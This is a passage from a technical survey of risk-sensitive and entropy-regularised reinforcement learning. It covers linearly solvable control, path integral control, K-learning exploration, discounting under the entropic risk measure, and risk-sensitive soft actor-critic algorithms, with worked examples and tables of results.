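### Dynamics without chance

In a deterministic environment, β drops out of the chance-only objective and, if βτ is below one, out of the optimum of the log-probability objective. In both cases the backup becomes

z(s) = Σ_a ρ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) z(s′),

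which is linear whatever β is. Ito and Kashima remark that the literature doesn't seem to have stated this explicitly even for the ordinary entropy-regularised problem.

β stays in the Shannon and Rényi objectives, although the Rényi backup is again linear. It is linear in exp((1/τ + β)V), while the policy still uses Q/τ, so a planner needs both numbers. A linear backup is therefore not enough to show that the parameters have merged.

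Nearly deterministic dynamics don't meet the condition. Suppose an action leads to a state worth −10 with probability 0.001, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Its risk-neutral value is −0.01. At β = −0.1 the action is worth −0.017, which is close to that, but at β = −1 it is worth −3.1. How much randomness a designer can ignore depends on β times the size of the rare loss.

### Choosing the next state directly

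Todorov's linearly solvable Markov decision processes remove the distinction between actions and outcomes. Left alone, the system moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′|s), its passive dynamics. The agent picks any other distribution u(s′|s) over the same next states and pays τ KL(u‖p). With a reward r(s) that depends only on the state, the variational formula gives

z(s) = exp(r(s)/τ) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′), with u(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) z(s′).

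This has the form of the merged backup, but here the agent can carry out the whole tilt. If it can directly choose the probabilities of the three results in the example, it picks 0.108, 0.885 and 0.007. It then receives 2.23 on average, minus a penalty of 0.46 for departing from the passive dynamics, so its actual net return equals the computed value of 1.77. An agent facing a real coin computes the same value, but its actual net return is 1.00.

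Todorov's agent is therefore risk-neutral even though its value formula looks risk-seeking. The objective has one parameter because its only random variable is one the agent controls. Ito and Kashima object that few real systems let the controller freely choose the distribution of next states. A steering command, for instance, changes where a car is likely to go but doesn't control the wind.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2011), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, bring risk back into this setting. They apply the entropic risk measure to the value of the next state and replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence whose order depends on the risk parameter. In rewards, with a general temperature, their solution is

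V(s) = r(s) + (1/κ) log Σ p(s′|s) exp(κV(s′)), where κ = 1/τ + β,

and the agent still chooses u(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) exp(V(s′)/τ). (They fix τ at 1 and minimise costs, so their α is −β.) The equation is linear in exp(κV).

The best value an agent with risk parameter β can reach equals the value of the uncontrolled system to an observer with risk parameter κ = β + 1/τ. The value function therefore depends on β and τ only through κ, but the policy also depends on τ separately.

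At β = −1/τ the sum is zero and the equation becomes V(s) = r(s) + Σ p(s′|s)V(s′), which gives the average return of the uncontrolled system. The agent still steers towards better states, however. Dvijotham and Todorov explain cases like this with a game in which, after the agent picks u, an opponent replaces it with another distribution and incurs a KL penalty for the change. The system then moves with probabilities proportional to p(s′|s) exp(κV(s′)). When κ is zero, the opponent exactly undoes the agent's steering, and when κ is negative, the system drifts towards worse states.

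Changing β also changes the penalty on control, because the order of the divergence changes with it. Comparing a cautious agent with a bold one therefore doesn't isolate their attitudes to risk. Dvijotham and Todorov defend the substitution partly by showing that their divergence between two normal distributions with the same covariance is the same at every order. The problem therefore disappears for a noisy continuous system in the limit of short time steps.

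One test of the method used a point mass that moves over two hills under gravity and random pushes. The cost is lower at greater heights. One hill is slightly taller, and the other is broader, so a small push is less likely to send the mass down it. With τ = 1, the agent with β = 0.1 stayed mostly on the taller hill and the agent with β = −0.1 mostly on the broader one, while the risk-neutral agent divided its time almost equally. Even these small values of β changed the behaviour considerably in this problem, where two solutions are nearly tied.

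The linear equation also lets a designer reuse solutions. If two tasks share the same dynamics and running rewards but have different final rewards, a weighted sum of their exp(κV) functions solves a third task exactly. The third task's final reward is (1/κ) times the logarithm of the same weighted sum of the two tasks' exp(κ · final reward).

### Steering with the noise

Path integral control applies this idea to continuous time. Noise of strength σ moves the system, and the controller adds a push u in the same direction, at a control cost of (w/2)u² per unit of time. By Girsanov's theorem, the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled paths is the average of u²/(2σ²), integrated over time. The average control cost is therefore c times this divergence, where c = σ²w is the cost per nat.

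In several dimensions this works only if the same c applies in every direction, which requires

σσᵀ = cW⁻¹,

where W is the matrix of control costs. Control must be cheap where the noise is strong. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) reads the corresponding risk-sensitive condition in this way and notes that the designer has to tune the control weights to satisfy it. The control cost is then partly a mathematical convenience and may not reflect what fuel or wear really costs.

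Van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, show that the method also covers risk-sensitive problems under the same condition. In rewards, the value of a state is

V(x) = (1/κ) log E₀[exp(κ · return)], where κ = 1/c + β.

E₀ averages over uncontrolled paths, and the return leaves out the control cost. One can estimate the value by simulating the system with the controller switched off. Dvijotham and Todorov obtain the same result from their discrete model by letting the time step shrink to zero.

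Van den Broek and colleagues give the optimal push for a system where there is no drift, σ = w = 1, and the final cost is half the squared distance from a target. With one unit of time left, the push is 1/(1 + κ) times the distance to the target.

| β | κ = 1 + β | Push per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 2.00 |
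| → −2 | → −1 | → ∞ |

At β = −1 the two parameters have equal size and opposite sign, so they cancel in the value, as they do in Dvijotham and Todorov's model. The value is then the average return of the uncontrolled system. The parameters still affect the controller, which pushes twice as hard as a risk-neutral one.

If the possible costs are bounded, the optimal control goes to zero at both extremes of risk preference, so more risk aversion doesn't always mean more control. An infinitely optimistic agent expects the noise to carry it to the best result without any control, while an infinitely pessimistic one expects the noise to produce the worst result whatever it does.

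Between the extremes, the sign of κ determines whether the agent responds mainly to regions with low final costs, which Van den Broek and colleagues call targets, or to regions with high ones, which they call threats. When κ is clearly positive, the agent steers mainly towards targets and responds little to threats, and when κ is clearly negative, it steers away from threats and responds little to targets.

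With two equally good targets at −1 and 1, the best plan is to stay near the middle at first, since the noise may bring the agent closer to one of them without any control effort. The agent commits to a target when the remaining time falls to 1/σ². For strong targets, the risk parameter changes how hard the agent pushes but not when it commits.

They also placed a target directly beside a threat and simulated 1,000 runs at each of β = 1, 0, −1 and −3. As β fell, the most common total cost rose and very high costs became rarer. This is the usual trade-off under risk aversion, shown here in a problem whose final cost isn't quadratic.

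The equivalence that Kataoka and colleagues prove between risk-sensitive control and Rényi divergence minimisation ties noise to control cost in a similar way. Their target distribution weights each uncontrolled path by exp(return/τ). If h and g are the matrices through which the noise and the control enter the system, their matching condition is

hhᵀ = [τ/(1 − βτ)] gW⁻¹gᵀ,

and the divergence has order 1 − βτ. Comparing this with van den Broek and colleagues' condition gives c = τ/(1 − βτ), or 1/τ = 1/c + β. The temperature of the target is therefore 1/κ, the merged temperature from 2012. It is not the price of a nat, which is still c.

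Kataoka and colleagues add the interpretation as a divergence, whose order matters less than one might expect. Because noise and control act in the same directions, a controller that observes the state can in principle reproduce the target distribution exactly. The minimum divergence is then zero at every order, and the same control attains it.

Kataoka and colleagues show that the risk-sensitive controller multiplies that push by 1 − βτ. In the table's row for β = −0.5, the target has τ = 2, so the factor is 2. The push that reproduces the target is 0.33 per unit of distance, and doubling it gives the risk-sensitive push of 0.67. The risk attitude affects the controller through both the target's temperature and this rescaling.

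### Optimism about unknown values

K-learning also uses a single parameter, but its optimism concerns what the agent doesn't know rather than the randomness of outcomes. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* derives it by starting with an agent that is uncertain about the value X_a of each action. To explore well, the agent uses an upper bound on the expected value of the best action.

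Because the exponential is increasing, exp(max X_a/τ) is the largest of the terms exp(X_a/τ), and so is at most their sum. Taking expectations and logarithms, and using the fact that the entropic risk measure with positive β is at least the mean, gives

E[max_a X_a] ≤ τ log Σ_a exp(C_a/τ), where C_a = τ log E[exp(X_a/τ)].

C_a is the entropic risk measure of X_a with β = 1/τ. The right-hand side is a soft value with an entropy bonus, so the agent that attains it follows a Gibbs policy with temperature τ. Both parameters come from the single exponential at the start of the derivation.

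For a given temperature τ, β = 1/τ is the smallest value that guarantees the bound for every belief. A larger β also works, but it makes every C_a larger and so loosens the bound. The bound can fail if β is smaller. For example, suppose ten actions are each independently worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the best of them is worth 0.998 on average. With τ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.16 when β = 10 but only 0.23 when β = 0, which is far too low.

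For longer problems, with rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses the backup

K(s,a) = E[r(s,a)] + (σ² + h²)/(2τ(n + 1)) + E[V(s′)], with V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(K(s,a)/τ).

Here n is the number of earlier visits to the state and action, h is the number of steps left afterwards, and σ measures the initial uncertainty about the average reward. The bonus shrinks as n grows. Known randomness in the next state enters only through the ordinary average of V(s′), so it doesn't make the agent risk-seeking. An agent following the posterior policy of control as inference, by contrast, stays optimistic about a fair coin no matter how many tosses it has seen.

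The temperature τ falls during learning, roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. For a single repeated choice among ten actions with σ = 1, τ is 1.04 in round 1, 0.25 in round 100 and 0.033 in round 10,000. As τ falls, the policy becomes greedier and the agent becomes more optimistic about actions it has rarely tried. In round 100, the bonus is about 2 for an untried action and 0.04 for one it has tried 50 times.

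The schedule guarantees that expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors. The agent can also choose τ in each episode by minimising the upper bound, a convex problem. The policy in K-learning is random only because the agent's knowledge is incomplete. If nothing is uncertain, the best τ is zero and the backup becomes the ordinary one.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) compares K-learning with soft Q-learning, which has the same Gibbs policy but plans with average values (β = 0). The test problem has N actions. The first pays 1, the second either always pays 2 or always pays −2, and the rest pay slightly less than 1. The agent considers the two versions of the second action equally likely, and can find out which one it faces by trying the action once.

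Soft Q-learning gives the unknown action its average value of 0. With ten actions and τ = 0.25, it tries that action 0.2% of the time, while K-learning tries it 75% of the time. Lowering the temperature widens the gap, because soft Q-learning then tries the action less often and K-learning tries it more often. The expected regret is 1.5 for the best possible agent and at most 2.2 for K-learning, regardless of the number of actions, but for soft Q-learning it grows at least in proportion to that number.

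In DeepSea, a harder test, the agent must move right at every step across an N × N grid, taking a small penalty each time, to reach the only positive reward. K-learning scaled to large grids, as did Thompson sampling, which draws a model from the agent's belief and acts optimally for it, but soft Q-learning didn't. O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the tables of values with small neural networks. Exploration is the main difficulty in all these problems, and the researchers acknowledge that soft methods do very well where it isn't.

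### Rewriting two temperatures as one

Ortega and Braun prove a theorem that seems to make all of these conditions unnecessary. It says that one can change the temperature of a decision without changing the resulting probabilities, provided one also changes the utilities. Let q be the reference distribution and p the solution at exponent β. To get the same p and the same value at temperature T, one replaces each payoff X(x) with

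X′(x) = X(x) + (T − 1/β) log [p(x)/q(x)].

Applying this at every chance node with T = τ turns any problem with two temperatures into a problem with one. Ortega and Braun use it to derive their decision trees, which have a separate temperature at each node, from a single free-energy principle.

The conversion doesn't save any work, because it requires p, the solution of the original problem. Substituting the formula for the tilted distribution makes this plainer:

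X′(x) = R_β(X) + T log [p(x)/q(x)].

The new payoff contains R_β(X), the very value that the planner wanted to compute.

The converted payoff also has little to do with the agent's preferences. In the gamble for 2.4 or 0 at β = −1, the tilted probability of winning is 0.083. Converting to T = 0.5 changes the payoff for winning from 2.4 to −0.29 and for losing from 0 to 0.91. Applying the risk-seeking exponent of 2 to these reversed payoffs recovers the cautious value of 0.606. If the true chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the converted payoff for winning becomes 1.36, although the prize is still 2.4.

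The conversion therefore does not make either parameter redundant, because the converted payoffs would give the wrong policy in a new environment. The original payoffs with separate τ and β would still describe the same agent there.

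## Discounting: risk of the total return or risk at each step

A discount factor below one splits risk-sensitive planning into two different problems. The agent can apply the entropic risk measure once, to the whole discounted return,

R_β(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

or it can apply the measure afresh at every step, to the value of the next state:

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ R_β(V(s′)) }.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* that the two coincide when γ = 1. Over short horizons they stay close if γ is close to one, which Enders and colleagues assume.

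### Why the risk parameter fades

For any positive constant c, the definition of the entropic risk measure gives

R_β(cX) = (1/β) log E[exp(βcX)] = c R_{cβ}(X).

Shrinking a gamble by a factor c therefore has the same effect on the agent's attitude as shrinking β by c.

Now write the total return as r₀ + γG₁, where G₁ is the return from step 1 onwards, discounted to step 1. The known reward r₀ passes through the risk measure unchanged, so the total is worth r₀ + γR_{βγ}(G₁). The agent evaluates everything after the first step with βγ instead of β. Repeating the argument gives βγ² from step 2 onwards, and in general

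V_t(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ R_{β_{t+1}}(V_{t+1}(s′)) }, with β_t = βγ^t.

Because β_t changes with time, the best action in a state can depend on when the agent gets there. The step-by-step backup uses the same β throughout, so it has a single solution V and a stationary optimal policy.

The chance-node backup with γ inside the exponential is also a step-by-step objective. It uses R_β(γV(s′)), which equals γR_{βγ}(V(s′)), so the effective risk parameter is βγ at every step and doesn't shrink further over time.

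The two objectives also differ in when the imaginary opponent in the variational formula changes the odds. If β is negative and applies to the total return, the opponent's penalty for changing the odds is 1/|β| per nat at every step. A change at step 50 carries the same penalty as a change now but lowers the return by only γ^50 as much, so the opponent barely changes the odds at late steps. The step-by-step objective discounts the penalty along with the rewards, so late changes are as worthwhile as early ones. The objective of Grau-Moya and colleagues is of this second kind, because both of its KL terms are inside the discounted sum.

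### Two plans in a different order

Suppose the agent gets the same offer twice, once now and once a step later. Each time, it can take a sure 1 or a gamble that pays 2.4 or 0 with equal probability, and it is paid immediately. Let γ = 0.5, β = −0.4 and τ be near zero. The gamble is worth 0.922 at β = −0.4 and 1.057 at β = −0.2.

| Plan | Risk of the total return | Risk at each step |
|---|---|---|
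| Sure reward, then sure reward | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| Sure reward, then gamble | 1.529 | 1.461 |

The agent with the total-return objective declines the first gamble and plans to accept the second. It follows this plan if it keeps track of the elapsed step, because it then uses β = −0.2. If it instead treats the second offer as a new problem, it returns to β = −0.4 and refuses. This is the time inconsistency that the literature associates with the total-return objective. Adding the accumulated discount γ^t to the state removes the inconsistency, because the policy is then stationary on the larger state space.

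Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take an infinite-horizon example from Jaquette (1976). Every other step, the agent chooses between two gambles. The first pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. With γ = 0.5 and β = −1, the step-by-step agent always chooses the second gamble. The total-return agent chooses it once and then switches permanently to the first. At its first decision, it values the first gamble at 0.68 and the second at 1.10. At its second decision, its risk parameter is only −0.25, and the values are 1.52 and 1.26. Jaquette proved that the optimal policy eventually stops changing if there are finitely many states, although it may keep changing if there are infinitely many.

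### What each objective gives up

The total-return objective does not yield a stationary policy, which economists saw early on as a defect. *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Hansen and Sargent, 2014) describes how the effects of the risk parameter "wear off" in earlier discounted models with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, until the agent follows the ordinary risk-neutral rule. Hansen and Sargent's version applies the risk adjustment recursively.

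The step-by-step objective keeps the stationary policy, but its value isn't the risk of the total return or of any other single quantity. It also depends on when the agent learns outcomes. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent receives 2.4 or 0 two steps from now, with γ = 0.5 and β = −1. The discounted return is 0.6 or 0 regardless of when the toss happens, and its entropic risk is 0.256. The step-by-step value is 0.215 if the toss happens during the first step and 0.152 if it happens during the second. The agent would therefore give up some reward to learn the result sooner, even though it can't act on it.

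Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, describe the choice in terms of safety. An agent that controls only the risk of the total return may still pass through dangerous states. The step-by-step objective discourages it from entering them at any time, which may be what the designer wants or may be too cautious. If danger at step 100 matters as much as danger now, a β that shrinks over time is hard to justify.

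### Adding the policy temperature

Now let the agent pay τ per nat for departing from its reference policy, and discount this penalty by γ^t along with the reward. In current-value units, which measure each reward at the time it arrives, the price of a nat is then the same at every step. For the total return, V_t(s) is the usual soft value, with the fading risk parameter inside the action values:

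Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ R_{β_{t+1}}(V_{t+1}(s′)).

One could also measure everything in present value. Then β stays constant and the price of a nat falls as τγ^t. The product of the two parameters at step t is βτγ^t in either case, so the fading doesn't depend on the choice of units. (Putting the log-probabilities of the actions inside the exponential leads to the same backup as long as βτ is below one, because the product only gets closer to zero later.)

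In the table, an agent chooses at every step between a sure reward of 1 and the gamble, with γ = 0.9, β = −1, τ = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy.

| Step t | β_t | β_t τ | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling, total return | Probability of gambling, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.606 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | −0.35 | −0.17 | 0.956 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 20 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 1.113 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
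| → ∞ | → 0 | → 0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The total-return agent approaches risk neutrality but never becomes greedy. Even in the limit, it takes the action with the lower mean 40% of the time, as any risk-neutral agent with this temperature would. With τ near zero, it would refuse the gamble for the first twelve steps and accept it at every step after that.

Fading also means that β can equal 1/τ at only one step. If β starts at 2 and τ = 0.5, their product is 1 at step 0 but only 0.35 at step 10. A larger initial β postpones the step at which β equals 1/τ.

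The step-by-step objective can keep β = 1/τ forever, but discounting still spoils the linear backup for z(s) = exp(V(s)/τ), because the factor γ becomes a power:

z(s) = Σ_a ρ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) { E[z(s′)] }^γ.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz obtain the same power of γ for the risk-sensitive backup without a policy temperature.

The linear form still holds for the total return if the agent does not discount the KL penalty. The value at the start is then τ log E_ρ[exp(discounted return/τ)], and the planner can compute it by linear steps backwards in time. But in current-value units, the temperature grows as τ/γ^t. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, it reaches 4.1 after 20 steps, and the agent gradually goes back to copying its reference policy.

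All of this assumes that γ expresses impatience. If it is instead the probability that the process continues after each step, the agent collects undiscounted rewards until a random end. The entropic risk of that total satisfies

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + (1/β) log [ 1 − γ + γ E[exp(βV(s′))] ] },

with a constant β and a stationary policy. At β = 0 this is the ordinary discounted backup. Adding a policy temperature with βτ = 1 even gives an equation that is linear in z, apart from a constant. The catch is that a risk-seeking agent may assign an infinite value to the small chance of a very long run. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, this happens once β reaches about 0.105.

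### Planning for the total return

*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) uses the fading risk parameter to plan for a risk-averse agent, without a policy temperature. It proves that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the time, so the agent doesn't need to remember its past rewards, as it generally would with CVaR.

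With an infinite horizon there is no last step from which to work backwards. Their algorithm therefore solves the risk-neutral problem first and uses its values as the starting point at some step T. It then applies the time-dependent backup for the first T steps and follows the risk-neutral policy afterwards. The loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

|β| γ^(2T) Δ²/8,

where Δ is the largest possible spread of the discounted return. The entropic risk of a quantity with spread Δ differs from its mean by at most |β|Δ²/8. At step T the risk parameter has shrunk by γ^T, and the error counts for γ^T less from the viewpoint of step 0, which gives the factor γ^(2T).

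For example, with γ = 0.9, β = −1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls below 0.01 at T = 34. Following an arbitrary policy after T would require 66 steps for the same guarantee. The running time grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

Hau and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of 100 steps on five small problems. They scored each policy by the worst mean total return over all return distributions within a KL distance of log 10, or 2.30 nats. Higher scores are better.

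| Method | Machine replacement | Gambler's ruin | Inventory 1 | Inventory 2 | River swim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return, β = −0.5 | −6.72 | 5.19 | 50.7 | 178 | 217 |
| Step by step, β = −0.5 | −10.00 | 4.76 | 24.9 | 150 | 217 |
| Risk-neutral | −6.53 | 2.29 | 40.6 | 186 | 300 |

The step-by-step method did worse than ignoring risk on four of the five problems. But the comparison favours the total-return method because the score is a risk measure of the total return. A step-by-step agent with the same β is also more cautious at later steps, so a milder β might have narrowed the gap.

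Searching over many values of β for the best score raised the total-return method's result on river swim to 303. When β did not fade, the best score from the search fell back to 217, and on machine replacement it fell from −6.73 to −10.00.

### Learning the step-by-step objective from data

A fixed β makes planning simpler, but learning can require a very large number of samples. Mortensen and Talebi studied an agent that can draw samples from a simulator for any state and action. They proved that in the worst case the number of samples must grow exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ), but their upper bound on the samples their algorithm needs had twice that exponent. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* analyses the same algorithm and removes the extra factor of two from the exponent. At γ = 0.9 and β = −1, this reduces the bound by a factor of about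 22,000.

*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, November 2026) extended the analysis to an agent that has only a fixed set of recorded transitions. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the records and subtracts a penalty from the reward of each action, with a larger penalty for actions that have few records. It then repeats the step-by-step backup. The penalty applies for either sign of β, so even an agent that seeks transition risk is pessimistic about actions it has little data on.

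For rewards between 0 and 1 and a small permitted error ε, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum with high probability if the number of records is of the order of

S C (e^x + e^(−x) − 2) / [d (1 − γ)² β² ε²], where x = β/(1 − γ),

up to logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, and C measures how poorly the records cover the optimal policy's choices. The quantity d is the smallest discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends in any state. If that policy never visits some state, d is zero and the guarantee says nothing.

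Bahrami and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same exponential factor. It is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of d(1 − γ), so how much data the problem really needs is still partly open. As β goes to zero, the lower bound becomes the known one for risk-neutral learning. Dividing the two shows how much risk sensitivity adds to the worst case:

(e^x + e^(−x) − 2)/x².

At γ = 0.9, this ratio is 1.09 for β = −0.1 and 220 for β = −1. It is also 220 for β = −0.1 if γ rises to 0.99. To keep the ratio constant as the horizon lengthens, a designer has to reduce |β| in proportion to 1 − γ.

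## Risk-sensitive soft actor-critic algorithms

When there are too many states for a table of values, an agent can instead train neural networks on sampled transitions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this for the soft planner with β = 0, and several later algorithms add a risk parameter to it. Adding one is difficult because minimizing squared error fits a network to the ordinary average of its samples, while the entropic risk measure requires an average of exponentials.

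### The ordinary algorithm

SAC stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains two kinds of network on random batches of them. The critic estimates Q(s,a) and the actor represents the policy π(a|s). For each transition, the algorithm draws a next action a′ from the current policy and computes the target

y = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − τ log π(a′|s′)].

The Q on the right comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic, which stops the target from shifting too quickly. Training reduces the squared error (Q(s,a) − y)². The mean of the targets minimizes the average squared error, so the critic learns to average over next states and next actions, although each target uses only one of each.

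The actor minimises the average of τ log π(a|s) − Q(s,a) over its own actions. Up to a constant, this equals τ KL(π‖G), where G is the Gibbs policy for the current Q-values, so the actor moves as close to G as its network allows.

Most versions train two critics and use the lower estimate, because the actor would otherwise favor actions whose value a single critic overestimates. The lower of two estimates equals their average minus half the gap between them, so the algorithm is somewhat pessimistic even at β = 0. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* that the minimum causes a persistent underestimate when the critics' estimates differ widely.

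### An exponential critic that failed to learn

Enders and colleagues apply the Shannon objective to a version of SAC for discrete actions. To get rid of the logarithm, their first algorithm learns Y(s,a) = exp(βQ(s,a)) instead of Q. The target for one transition is

exp{β[r + γτH(s′)]} Σ π(a′|s′) Y(s′,a′)^γ,

where H(s′) is the entropy of the policy in the next state. The algorithm can sum over all the next actions, so only the next state is a sample. Averaging these targets gives the exponential average that the risk measure requires.

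The derivation assumes that γ is close to one and replaces E[X^γ] with (E[X])^γ. When β applies to the total return, discounting shrinks the risk parameter over time, and this replacement removes that effect. The experiments use γ = 0.99 and episodes of 200 steps. Over an episode, the exact total-return objective would reduce β from −2 to about −0.27, so the approximation is not a small one.

With the exponential critic, the agent learned reasonably well at β = 0.1 but learned never to move at β = 0.01 and at negative values. Enders and colleagues suspect that learning Y instead of Q causes this failure, and a short calculation supports them. The algorithm recovers Q by taking the logarithm of Y and dividing by β, so a small error e in Y becomes an error of about e/(βY) in Q. At β = 0.01, where Y is usually near one, an error of 0.01 shifts Q by about 1. At β = −1, a Q of 10 corresponds to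 a Y of 0.000045, and the network would have to distinguish such numbers from zero.

### What the log-form target estimates

Their second algorithm learns Q directly. The equation it should solve is

Q(s,a) = (1/β) log E[exp{β[r + γ(Q(s′,a′) + τH(s′))]}],

with the expectation over both the next state and the next action. The buffer supplies only one next state for each recorded transition. Enders and colleagues therefore drop the average over next states and use the target

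y(s′) = (1/β) log Σ π(a′|s′) exp{β[r + γ(Q(s′,a′) + τH(s′))]}.

They acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate and report that it works well in practice. The published loss also determines what the critic estimates instead. Within one next state, the reward and the entropy are known, so they pass through the risk measure unchanged. Moving γ outside the risk measure changes β to βγ, which leaves

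y(s′) = r + γ{τH(s′) + R_βγ[Q(s′,a′)]}.

Here the risk measure covers only the random draw of a′. Minimising the squared error then sets Q(s,a) to the mean of y(s′) over next states:

Q(s,a) = r + γ E{τH(s′) + R_βγ[Q(s′,a′)]}.

The average over next states is now outside the logarithm, so the critic is neutral to transition risk and β acts only on the randomness of the agent's next action. The critic values the earlier gamble for 2.4 or 0 at its mean of 1.2, whatever β is. In the chance-only objective, by contrast, β acts on the randomness of outcomes and not on that of the agent's actions.

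The parameter still has some effect while the policy is random. Suppose the next state offers actions worth 1 and 0, and the agent takes the better one 88% of the time. Ignoring entropy and discounting, the critic's value for that state is 0.88 when β = 0 and 0.81 when β = −1. A risk-averse agent therefore prefers states in which sampling a worse action would reduce the return only slightly.

Even this effect disappears when the policy is deterministic, because the sum over next actions then has one term and the target reduces to r + γQ(s′,a′). Enders and colleagues set τ to zero after 800,000 of the 2 million training steps. The greedy policy then minimizes the actor loss, and the only exact solution of the two losses is the risk-neutral optimum. Any effect of β on the final policy must therefore come from imperfect training, such as the influence of the early random phase on the networks.

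In their implementation, Enders and colleagues replace the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly once an error exceeds 2. When errors are large, this shifts the estimate from the mean towards the median, whatever the value of β. The algorithm also divides rewards by their standard deviation in the buffer, so the reported β is not in the environment's units. If that standard deviation were 4, a reported β of −2 would correspond to −0.5.

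To avoid overflow, the code subtracts the largest Q-value before taking exponentials. This is right for positive β, but for negative β the smallest Q-value produces the largest exponential, so subtracting the smallest would be safer.

### Deliveries under changed demand

The experiment uses a 5×5 grid where items appear at random and vanish after ten steps. The agent can carry one item at a time. It receives a reward of −1 for each move and 15 for each delivery to a fixed cell. Enders and colleagues trained it on one spatial distribution of items and tested it on twelve, including the original.

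They measured performance by the gain over the greedy rule of heading for the most profitable available item. For each shifted distribution, they divided this gain by the gain of an ordinary SAC agent trained on the same distribution. The table shows the average of these ratios over the shifted distributions.

| Method | Share of the achievable gain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 20% |
| Risk-averse SAC, β = −2 | Up to 53% |
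| SAC with τ above zero to the end | About 60% |
| SAC on altered training data | 60–80% |

For the last method, they moved at least 40% of the training items to uniformly random cells, which requires a simulator that the designer can change. The entropy method does not require this, but it performed worse on the original distribution as τ rose. The risk-averse agent outperformed ordinary SAC even on the original distribution. It also beat the entropy method in a weighted average of the two scores when the original distribution had a weight of at least 37%.

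A gain on the original distribution is surprising if β is supposed to trade average return for safety. Enders and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse objective reduces variance and so helps the agent converge to a better policy. The derivation above also suggests an effect on training, though not through variance in the environment, which the loss does not penalise. The results show that changing the target helped in this task. They provide little evidence about whether aversion to transition risk makes an agent robust, because the algorithm doesn't implement such aversion.

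The comparison is also limited by having only three training runs per configuration, each with a different random seed. Enders and colleagues tested the run with the best validation reward. All seeds converged well for small |β|, but only some did for larger values. Performance under shifted demand improved as β decreased to −2, then became erratic, and collapsed when |β| was too large.

A further experiment combined a negative β with a τ that stayed above zero. No combination beat the best result from either parameter alone, and some runs with τ at 0.15 or 0.2 learned poor policies. The policy remains random in this setup, so β has a lasting effect on the critic's solution. However, β lowers the value of states where random actions reduce the return, while the entropy bonus encourages random actions. The two parameters therefore work partly against each other, and combining them need not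 make the agent more robust. An algorithm in which β acts on the item arrivals might give a different result.

### A transform for unbiased targets

Ito and Kashima avoid the bias by changing both sides of the squared error. In terms of rewards, their transform is

f(v) = (exp(βv) − 1)/β.

The critic loss at one state and action is

½ { f(Q(s,a) − r) − E[f(V(s′))] }².

The expectation appears outside every logarithm, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The loss is smallest when f(Q − r) equals the average of f(V(s′)). Inverting f gives the intended backup, Q = r + R_β(V(s′)).

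At β = −1, f turns the gamble's payoffs of 2.4 and 0 into 0.909 and 0. The transformed values average 0.455, and applying the inverse of f to that average gives 0.606.

A second loss fits the state's value V(s) to the average of f(Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)) over the agent's actions, and the actor maximises the same average. The log-probability is therefore inside the exponential. As β goes to zero, f(v) approaches v, and all three losses become those of ordinary SAC. The network outputs Q itself, so a small β doesn't magnify the network's errors the way it does for the exponential critic of Enders and colleagues.

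A large |β| still causes trouble because the gradient of the critic loss contains the factor exp(β(Q − r)). If the expected future cost is 500, this factor is about 3.3 million at β = −0.03 and 3 × 10⁻⁷ at β = 0.03. Updates can therefore explode for a risk-averse agent and vanish for a risk-seeking one. In Ito and Kashima's pendulum task, learning failed when |β| exceeded 0.03. They note that the limit depends on the scale of the costs and that the same problem affects exponential utility in general.

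Agents were trained to swing up and balance a pendulum of length 1.0, with τ = 0.1 and β between −0.02 and 0.02. Their training results did not differ noticeably. When they were tested without retraining on pendulums of length 1.25 and 1.5, the more risk-averse agents' performance declined less. The distribution of costs hardly changed for the most risk-averse agent (β = −0.02), while the ordinary SAC agent had a second cluster of runs with high costs at length 1.5. Risk-seeking agents did worse than ordinary SAC.

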